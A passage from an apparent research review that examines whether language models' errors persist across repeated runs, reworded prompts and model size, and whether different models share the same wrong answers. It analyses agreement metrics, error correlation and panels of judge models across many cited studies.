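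Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. But their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. A model that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a small model may score well because it fails the same tasks every time.

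They also compared three levels of difficulty on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. As tasks became harder, outcomes became steadily more consistent for some models and less consistent for others.

In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.0% on very long ones. The paper also compares the variance of success rates on long and short tasks, but variance should increase somewhat as success falls towards 50%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which gives 0.18 at 76.3% and 0.25 at 52.0%. The lower success rate alone could therefore increase the variance by 38%.

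Long tasks can also produce repeated failures. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found that results varied most on complex tasks involving several business applications, and attributes this to the larger number of decisions. But on one expense-claim task, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent that attempted AI research projects beat the existing method in only 1 of 15 runs. That is a fairly consistent outcome, although the paper compares its varied results with those of Hägele and colleagues. Any inconsistency was in how much the agent achieved before failing.

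Variation between runs may also combine failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, never look up something it needed to know, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. One hypothesis is that lost information causes most of the extra variation in long runs, while the other two causes matter about as much in short runs as in long ones. Researchers could test this by repeating the relevant information just before the decision, and separately by prompting the agent to look for anything missing. Failures that persisted despite both changes would probably be bad choices. The failed Django run looks most like a failure to look something up, since the successful run looked through more of the code before changing it.

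## Whether larger models are less sensitive to the wording of a prompt

Repeated runs use identical prompts, but people often phrase the same question differently. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or scores change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. In recent comparisons within model families, larger models were mostly less sensitive. Some older studies found no benefit from size, partly because they searched for the worst prompts or marked answers too rigidly. Most of this evidence combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't directly show whether larger models are more likely to repeat the same errors when a prompt is reworded.

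### A stable score can hide changing answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in two wordings.

| Number of questions | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | right | right |
| 15 | right | wrong |
| 15 | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong |

Researchers often measure prompt sensitivity by the standard deviation of scores across wordings, or by the gap between the best and worst scores. This model scores 80% with either wording, so both measures are zero. But comparing individual answers shows that 30 switch between right and wrong, and that only 5 of the 20 errors made with wording A recur with wording B.

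Some studies instead choose the best and worst wording separately for each question. In the example, that gives scores of 95% and 65%, a gap of 30 points. This version of the gap grows quickly with the number of wordings. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each wording of a question correctly, its average accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy with the worst of 11 wordings is only 31%, because it has to answer all 11 correctly.

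Real models behave somewhat like the one in the table. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models from two families and found that a single wording was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation on individual questions came from the combination of wording and question, and such effects largely cancel out in an average score. The figure was above 70% on some tasks, including one that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

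### Early evidence that size did not help

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and option numbering. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and for Llama-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task.

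Large gaps remained at 70 billion parameters, so size alone did not eliminate sensitivity to prompt format. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats per task, the median gap was 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B but only 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, which, unlike that Llama model, had undergone instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 had the smaller gap even though its answers had to match the expected text, a rule that produced larger gaps in their other tests.

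Changing the prompt's format could even reverse which model size scored higher. In 14% of cases where either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other model led by at least two points with a different format.

One of their examples shows how a shared format can make errors look consistent. On a task with four possible labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25% if the labels were equally common, so the model must have strongly favored wrong labels when the colons were present. Those errors would have looked persistent in any test that kept the colons.

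In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models, covering more than 6.5 million instances. According to Sadrieh's summary, rewording changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. A larger model's higher score on a single wording is therefore weak evidence that it is better. On 29 of the tasks, an answer had to match the reference text exactly, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as an error.

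*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence against the idea that larger models are less sensitive to wording. Cao, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of a set of ordinary user requests, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's response with its own and estimated the probability that the model's was better. The table gives the average of these probabilities as a percentage win rate, with the best and worst wordings chosen separately for each request.

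| Model | Average | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45 points higher with its best wording than with its worst, and its scores had a larger standard deviation than those of the 7-billion-parameter model. Even models in the same family rarely had the same worst wording for a request. It was the same for all three Llama models in only about 2% of cases.

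Higher average scores may also explain the increase for Llama. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), which grows as p rises towards 50%. A rise in the average win rate from 19.5% to 29.2% would increase it by about 15%, close to the 17% increase measured between the 7B and 70B models. For Gemma, the same calculation gives an expected increase of 29%, but the measured increase was 62%. This check is rough because win rates are not yes-or-no outcomes, but it suggests that the Llama result is weak evidence of growing sensitivity and that the Gemma result is stronger evidence.

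These results concern the quality of responses, and a response can lose to GPT-4 Turbo's without being wrong. They do not show whether a larger model repeats its factual errors.

### Some of the sensitivity came from the marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether the scoring method creates apparent prompt sensitivity. They gave seven instruction-tuned models 12 differently worded prompt templates, with random decoding turned off, and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it wrote. In the alternative method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the written response matched the correct answer.

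Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under conventional marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when Gemini judged the answers, and human annotators largely agreed with Gemini's judgments. On mathematics problems, where the conventional method simplified expressions before comparing them, both methods found little variation. A well-designed automatic marker can therefore avoid overstating the effect of wording.

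This result weakens the earlier findings, since Sclar and colleagues also mostly compared the probabilities of the options. But it doesn't overturn them, because Sclar and colleagues mainly tested base models, which are less likely to write a clear answer for a judge to read.

Average scores were stable across templates, but marks on individual questions sometimes changed. Human annotators marked all 12 responses to each of 50 questions per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions had the same mark with every template, but on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, only 52% did. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 73%. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, but it also means that the mark changed at least once for about a quarter of questions.

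Their figures allow an estimate for wrong answers alone. They report Fleiss' kappa, a version of the agreement measure introduced earlier that works for more than two sets of marks. If the kappa across templates is κ and average accuracy is q, the chance that an error with one template is also an error with another is

1 − (1 − κ)q

For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.77. Given the model's overall accuracy of 90%, about 79% of its errors would remain errors with a different template. This share is never lower than κ, which was at least 0.67 on every benchmark, so most errors remained when the template changed, although the model may have chosen a different wrong answer. The sample did not include both a small and a large model from any one family, so it can't show whether this changes with model size.

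### Instruction tuning and natural wording

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that both scaling up and instruction tuning generally made models more stable across prompt wordings. The decline in reliability described in their title, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, refers to other problems, such as errors on easy questions and wrong answers where earlier models had given no usable answer.

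"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text editing, using 15 natural prompts for each task. Tuned models were clearly less sensitive to wording than base models, and the largest tuned LLaMA and BLOOM models and the newer GPT-4 version were the least sensitive. But at every level of difficulty, wording still affected whether models answered some questions correctly. For example, a model could fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

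This test measures average behavior over natural wordings, whereas Cao and colleagues looked for the worst of 11 wordings of each request. A model can become more consistent across most wordings and still do badly on one. This test also scored correctness, while Cao and colleagues scored responses by a judge's preference.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to isolating wrong answers, because they separate them from "avoidant" responses, which include refusals and text that doesn't answer the question. They measured how stable a model's correctness was across different wordings, and separately how stable its avoidance of wrong answers was. Tuned models were more stable on both measures, even though they gave wrong answers more often. This could partly reflect steadier errors. A base model might wrongly answer Mercury to one wording and produce irrelevant text for another, while a tuned model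 answers Mercury both times. But the scoring records only that an answer was wrong, so it would not detect a switch from one wrong answer to another, such as from Mercury to Venus.

The effects of size and tuning are easy to confuse. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) compared how far the meaning of nine models' responses moved when the prompt changed. On its scale, where higher numbers mean more movement, GPT-2 Large scored 0.64 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.42. But among the newer tuned models, Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, scored lower (0.43) than MythoMax, with 13 billion (0.46). The oldest and smallest models had little or no tuning, so the overall trend doesn't establish that size was responsible.

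Training can also reduce sensitivity without changing a model's size. Sadrieh found that training on several wordings of the same instruction pushed 57% of a model's trainable weights in conflicting directions. Resolving these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

### Hard problems, easy problems and irrelevant details

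A model that always fails is as insensitive to wording as one that always succeeds. Sensitivity can therefore rise as a model improves from failing to mediocre, then fall as it becomes reliable. Studies that use hard tasks may find the rise, while those that use easy tasks may find the fall.

The Alice in Wonderland problem shows the first part of this pattern. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), from the research group LAION, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is also his sister. Their four versions of the problem differ only in the numbers. Because the correct answer changes too, this tests whether a model solves equivalent problems equally well, rather than how it responds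 to rewording.

GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version of the problem and almost always right on another, with 60 attempts at each. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely. Many weaker models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero on every version, so their scores could hardly vary. When the researchers asked an easier question about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has, the large swings mostly disappeared, so the models could evidently read the numbers and add them.

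Nezhurina and colleagues also found that on versions of a problem that a model usually failed, its most common answer was a wrong number, so a majority vote would not have helped. Such an error is consistent across repeats of the exact problem but can disappear when one number changes.

Larger reasoning models had higher average scores on related problems, but most models' scores still varied a lot between versions of a problem. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on the harder problems of MATH-500. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only a little. These models may have seen similar problems in training, which can make scores stable on those problems but not on others. After Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the original problem, it solved most versions of that problem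 but still did badly on a slightly different one about Alice and her brother Bob. All these models are now old, and the test uses only a few closely related puzzles.

Graham and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on much easier material. Besides their main test of contradictions, they asked 20 short questions in three versions each, one neutral and two with an irrelevant cue. For example, they asked whether people lose most of their body heat through the head, and mentioned that the user had either a premium or a free account. They also asked whether driving barefoot is illegal in the US, and either offered a tip or made a threat. They drew 20 responses to each version and had a judge model group the 60 responses to each question by the position they took.

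Every one of the 16 ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models held a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of them did so on all 20. To find the source of any variation, Graham and colleagues split the entropy of the pooled responses into two parts:

total spread = spread within each framing + extra spread from pooling the framings

Suppose a model always answers "no" under two framings and always "yes" under the third. The total spread is 0.64, all of it due to the framing. If the model instead answers "yes" a third of the time under every framing, the total is still 0.64, but none of it is due to the framing. Wherever the real models showed appreciable spread, most of it was variation among answers to the same framing. Experiments that sample only one answer per wording could easily make this variation look like prompt sensitivity.

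The test does not support a definite conclusion about size, because nearly all the models score close to the maximum. Like the main test, it also does not isolate wrong answers.

### Size comparisons with reworded questions

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) provides the clearest recent comparison of sizes. It tested small and larger models from three families on general knowledge and mathematics questions. Choi used the original wording and two paraphrases of each question, and shuffled the answer options eight times for each wording. For each question, Choi calculated the accuracy with each wording and the standard deviation of those three accuracies. The table gives the average standard deviation in percentage points, converted from Choi's logarithmic score. The ratio is this average divided by the error rate.

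| Model | General: error rate | General: variation | Ratio | Maths: error rate | Maths: variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9% | 22.0 | 1.00 | 26.2% | 26.4 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | 10.7 | 0.82 | 13.7% | 11.6 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.8% | 10.4 | 0.88 | 6.6% | 7.4 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.3% | 15.8 | 0.52 | 65.6% | 15.1 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.5% | 11.5 | 0.79 | 10.1% | 9.2 | 0.92 |
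| Qwen3-4B | 19.8% | 13.9 | 0.70 | 5.8% | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.4% | 11.4 | 0.85 | 6.5% | 6.1 | 0.94 |

Larger models varied less in every comparison except Qwen3 on mathematics, where the smaller model was also slightly more accurate. Choi suggests that Qwen3-4B benefited from learning from stronger models. Qwen3-30B-A3B also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does not use much more computation per answer than Qwen3-4B.

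The comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama models is biased against the smaller model. Choi kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in all eight option orders under one or two of the three wordings, but not all three. This guarantees that the smaller model's answers vary with the wording, while the larger models' answers may or may not. The Mistral and Qwen3 comparisons avoid this bias.

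Choi's measure covers both right and wrong answers, but the ratio gives some indication of how much errors depend on wording. It is zero if a model makes errors equally often with all three wordings of each question, and highest if the errors on each question occur with only one wording. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio rises with size in all six comparisons. Rewording therefore changed fewer of the larger models' answers overall, but their remaining errors depended more on the wording. This finding is tentative because the question set leaves out questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was unreliable with every wording, and larger models may make many of their most persistent errors on such questions.

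A model can also become more consistent while making more mistakes. When Choi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to check its answers against a paraphrase, its variation on mathematics fell from 26.4 to 20.1 points, but its error rate rose from 26.2% to 31.5%.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, offer a possible reason why larger models are less sensitive to wording. They asked models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of items, such as the lengths of two rivers, using six wordings and both orders of the names. They also asked for each item's value separately. The smaller models often chose according to the order of the names, the fame of the items or common word associations, even when their own estimates implied the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the item with the higher value was in the position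 the model favored. The 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their estimates when those were accurate, but models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did not. Letting the models reason before answering narrowed the difference between sizes.

Suppose someone asks whether Mercury or Jupiter has the shorter day. A model that always picks the first planet named will be wrong in this order but right if the names are swapped, while a model that has learned the false claim that Mercury's day is shorter will be wrong both times. If the errors that disappear in larger models are mainly those caused by name order, learned falsehoods will cause a larger share of the remaining errors, and those errors should persist when the names are reordered. Choi's ratio could miss this shift because it averages over eight orders of the options. An error caused by option order can occur equally often with every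 wording, in which case it counts as consistent even though shuffling the options would remove it.

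## Whether different large models make the same mistakes

Two models can each make consistent errors without making the same ones. If one always answers Mercury when asked which planet has the shortest day and the other always answers Venus, each is very consistent when resampled, but they give different wrong answers. In comparisons of many models, the more accurate ones choose the same wrong answers more often, even if different companies built them. None of these comparisons fully separates the effects of parameter count and training compute from the effect of accuracy.

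Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated samples from one strong model and 0.42 across six different models with similar accuracy. On average, a vote among three of the different models was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the single best one. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

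### How accuracy limits shared error

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, with each answer scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The share of questions that both models get wrong is

S = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Gorbett and colleagues apply the formula to true-or-false claims, where two wrong answers must match. With more than two answer options, S also includes questions on which the models choose different wrong answers.

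The share of questions that two models both get wrong cannot exceed the lower of their error rates. If the rates are 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the weaker model misses every question that the stronger one misses. Two pairs of models with these error rates can therefore differ tenfold in how many errors they share.

Unequal accuracy limits the correlation, just as it limits kappa. If p₁ is the higher error rate, the largest possible value is

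ρ_max = √( p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂)) )

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the correlation (phi) between their errors can be at most 0.69. If the rates are 40% and 5%, it can be at most 0.28. The correlation reaches these limits when the weaker model makes all of the stronger one's mistakes.

Correlation and shared error can also move in opposite directions as models improve, as in these invented pairs.

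| | Two small models | Two large models | One small, one large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 40%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 40%, 10% |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.41 (the maximum) |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 23.2% | 6.4% | 10% |
| Chance that one model errs when the other does | 58% | 64% | 100% if the large model errs, 25% if the small one does |

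The large models are wrong together much less often than the small ones, but when one of them is wrong, the other is slightly more likely to be wrong too.

### Hundreds of models and their wrong answers

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of wrong answers, covering 71 models on HELM and 349 open models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Most of the leaderboard questions have ten options, so two models picking wrong options at random would match 12.7% of the time. When two models were both wrong on these questions, they matched 42% of the time on average, and every pair matched more often than chance. On HELM, the average was 60%, as noted earlier.

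Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They then used regression to estimate how agreement on wrong answers varies with each property of a pair of models, with the other properties held fixed. The table converts their results to percentage points. Standard deviations are calculated across the models or pairs in the data.

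| Difference between pairs | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation larger than average | +0.3 | not included |
| Sizes one standard deviation further apart | −2.2 | not included |

At a given accuracy, parameter count adds almost nothing. Size could still matter through accuracy, because larger models tend to be more accurate and this regression holds accuracy fixed. The HELM regression leaves out size, so its accuracy effect may include some effect of size. Neither regression includes training compute.

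The sample also makes the size results hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which left few small ones. More than 30 of the selected models have 14.77 billion parameters, the same as Qwen2.5-14B, and many of their names suggest they are fine-tuned or merged versions of it. Models of similar size may therefore agree because they share weights. The architecture variable would not fully account for this, since it groups models by broad design.

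A third data set, in which 20 models scored how well résumés fit job descriptions, showed a similar pattern. Errors, measured as the model's score minus a human's, had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. Models that agreed more with the human scores also had more similar errors.

Correlations of this kind can be high even if the models have nothing in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters toss separate coins to choose between 40% and 60% for every event, and half the events occur.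 Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The résumé scores have the same problem because they share a human rating. Agreement on wrong multiple-choice answers does not.

### Similarity corrected for accuracy

Goel and colleagues used their variant of kappa, which also counts matching correct answers. For each question, they calculate the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew from its own probabilities. Let A be the average of this chance over all questions, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and let k be the number of options. The agreement expected from independent models is

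C = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (k − 1)

and the similarity is (A − C) / (1 − C). For two models that each give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.7, C is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If their actual agreement is 0.64, their similarity is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25.

They applied the measure to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. It also rose when they used the older kappa, which compares only whether answers are right or wrong. They found no clear trend when they used a distance between the models' full probabilities, which does not correct for accuracy.

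However, this similarity can rise even if the models don't share more wrong answers. Suppose two models know the answers to the same questions and guess at random among four options on the rest.

| Share of questions that both models know | Similarity | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.44 | 33% |

In every row, the wrong answers match only as often as chance predicts. Similarity still rises because the chance level is calculated as if independent models answered unrelated sets of questions correctly, whereas real models tend to get the same questions right. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem, so their results are better evidence that accurate models share wrong answers.

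Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explains their trend. Average similarity was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, rising slightly for the hardest. But this average covers models of all accuracy levels, so it doesn't show whether the trend with accuracy would persist among questions of equal difficulty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in both measures. Accurate models may prefer some wrong options because they are close to the right one. A wrong answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error.

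Training after pretraining also seems to matter. The rise in similarity was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. In a small comparison of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the base version of Falcon3 had a similarity of 0.02 to 0.04 with base models from two other developers. For the instruction-tuned versions, the similarity was 0.16 to 0.17. The models were almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may tune their models on similar instruction data.

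Their main analysis includes neither parameter count nor training compute as a separate variable. But another of their experiments gives some idea of how many of a larger model's errors a smaller one shares. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and models with 7 to 9 billion on the same labelled examples for 15 tasks, each with two possible answers. On average, the smaller models answered 79.2% of test questions correctly and the larger ones 86.3%, and at least one model in a pair was right on 89.2%.

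The larger and smaller models were both wrong on 10.8% of questions, which is 79% of the larger models' errors. If the errors were independent, that share would have been only 21%. The larger models were wrong and the smaller ones right on only 2.9% of questions. Some of the overlap probably comes from shared training examples and differences in difficulty between tasks.

### Questions that defeat every model

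Results for pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models answer the same four questions, and each gets two wrong.

| | Questions model 1 misses | Questions model 2 misses | Questions model 3 misses | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | question 1 |
| Case B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | none |

In both cases, every pair of models shares exactly one error, and the correlation between their errors is zero. But choosing the best of the three answers to each question would give 75% accuracy in case A and 100% in case B.

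Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. A simpler version, which used one average correlation, predicted 2.1%. The actual rate was about 2.5 times this second prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

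The gap grew steadily with the number of models, from none for randomly chosen pairs to a ratio of 2.5 for the full set. Chen attributes this to a few questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up 5% of questions and each model independently misses 30% of the others, two models both fail on 13.6% of questions. Ten models all fail on 5.0%, and adding more hardly lowers that figure. A statistical model in which failures are only correlated predicts that the rate will keep falling towards zero as models are added.

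The table shows how many of the best model's errors all the other models shared. The last column is calculated from Chen's figures.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Error rate of the best model | All models wrong | Share of the best model's errors common to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open-ended mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 31% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 45% |
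| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 52 | 130 | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |

Thus even on MATH-500, about two-thirds of the problems that the best model missed were solved by at least one other model. The programming result is based on only five problems and fewer models. With fewer models, it is more likely that all of them will fail on a given problem.

The zero for GPQA is partly due to its multiple-choice format. If 52 models guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance that all of them would miss it is about one in three million. Chen therefore gave models 79 of the questions again without the options, and a panel of five models graded the answers. All the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%), whereas each of the 79 had been answered correctly by at least one model in multiple-choice form. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Studies that use multiple-choice questions can therefore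 miss problems that no model can solve without seeing the options.

These results are about models failing the same questions, which is different from giving the same wrong answer. Sixty-seven models could all miss a mathematics problem while giving many different answers. The study also didn't test whether larger models are more likely to fail the same questions, because its main pool mixes leading models with small ones.

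### Panels of judges and mixed families

Shared errors explain how a panel of nine leading models can be worth only about two independent votes, as in the result by Kohli that Gorbett and colleagues cite. A common formula for n equally correlated votes gives their independent equivalent as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two votes. Nine votes are worth two if r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. Kohli may have used a different calculation, but the formula shows why a moderate correlation is enough to make a large panel worth little.

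Judges also favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark open-ended answers without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

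A natural remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five data sets were true, and the team counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. For the family comparison, the team used probes, which they fitted in two ways. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

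| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, averaging method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims accepted by both, averaging method | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims accepted by both, logistic regression | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families reliably lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors. Some cross-family pairs included less accurate models, which partly hid the benefit. When the team compared only families with more than one model, error rates were nearly equal, and shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and stayed at 8.4% with the other.

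The formula for S explains why the benefit is so small. With the averaging method, independent errors alone would produce an overlap of about 5%, whichever families the models come from. Mixing families reduced only the part due to correlation, from 4.9% to 3.8%. Across individual pairs and data sets, shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate second model can matter much more than choosing one from another family.

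Accuracy also explains most of the difference between probes and the models' written verdicts. After the team equalised how often the two methods labelled claims "true", pairs of models accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written verdicts and 9.1% with the averaging probe. Errors were no less correlated for the probes (0.28) than for the written verdicts (0.25), so the improvement came from each model making fewer errors.

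Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. For example, if both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check finds 6 shared errors and misses 4. On three of the data sets, it found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts when the rates of "true" were equalised. It misses the most consistent errors, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

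Diversity doesn't compensate for large differences in accuracy either. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On difficult MMLU-Pro questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member of the group, because two weaker models could outvote it.

In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, accuracy also mattered more than diversity. Employers who used recent models from five companies hired the best candidates more often than employers who each picked a model at random, even though the recent models agreed more with one another. Agreement still hurt applicants. When 20 employers used different models and each interviewed its top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable.

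### Evidence that models differ

Other results suggest that models share few errors. Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap between the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-14B and those of Llama-3.1-70B. This figure measures something different from the 60% agreement on HELM, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

Suppose a smaller model repeats an error on 100 questions, and a larger one answers them too.

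| What the larger model does | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 60 |
| Gives a different wrong answer | 20 |
| Gives the same wrong answer, but not in every sample | 10 |
| Gives the same wrong answer in every sample | 10 |

Tan and colleagues' measure gives an overlap of 10%, because it counts only the last row and divides by all 100 questions. For the same pair of models, Kim and colleagues' measure gives an agreement of 50% (20 out of 40), because it leaves out the 60 questions that the larger model got right. The larger model could correct most of the smaller one's repeated errors but often give the same wrong answer when it was also wrong.

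The tasks also differ. Tan and colleagues' models answered in their own words, so they could make many different mistakes, while a multiple-choice test limits wrong answers to a few options. Removing the options can therefore make models less likely to give the same wrong answer and, as in Chen's GPQA test, more likely to fail on the same questions.

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller and larger models within families. Sixteen models from ten families each interpreted 15 invented psychotherapy cases repeatedly. The team measured each model's dissent, which is one minus the average similarity between its interpretations and those of the other models. Four families had a smaller and a larger member: DeepSeek V4 (Flash and Pro), Gemma 4 (26 and 31 billion parameters), Claude 4.5 (Haiku and Sonnet) and Mistral (Ministral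 14B and Mistral Large).

Models of different sizes clearly differed within the pairs, but in some families the larger model departed further from the group, and in others the smaller one did. This is evidence against a general rule that larger models converge. It does not show whether they make the same errors, because the cases have no single correct interpretation. The two Gemma models are also close in size.

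The 16 models gave very similar interpretations. By a measure that counts near-identical texts as one, they produced the equivalent of 1.69 different interpretations per case, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of a single model. The instructions probably contributed to this similarity, since they gave every model the same role, structure and list of ten therapeutic approaches to choose from. Which model differed most depended on which models Vega-Barbas and colleagues included in the group.

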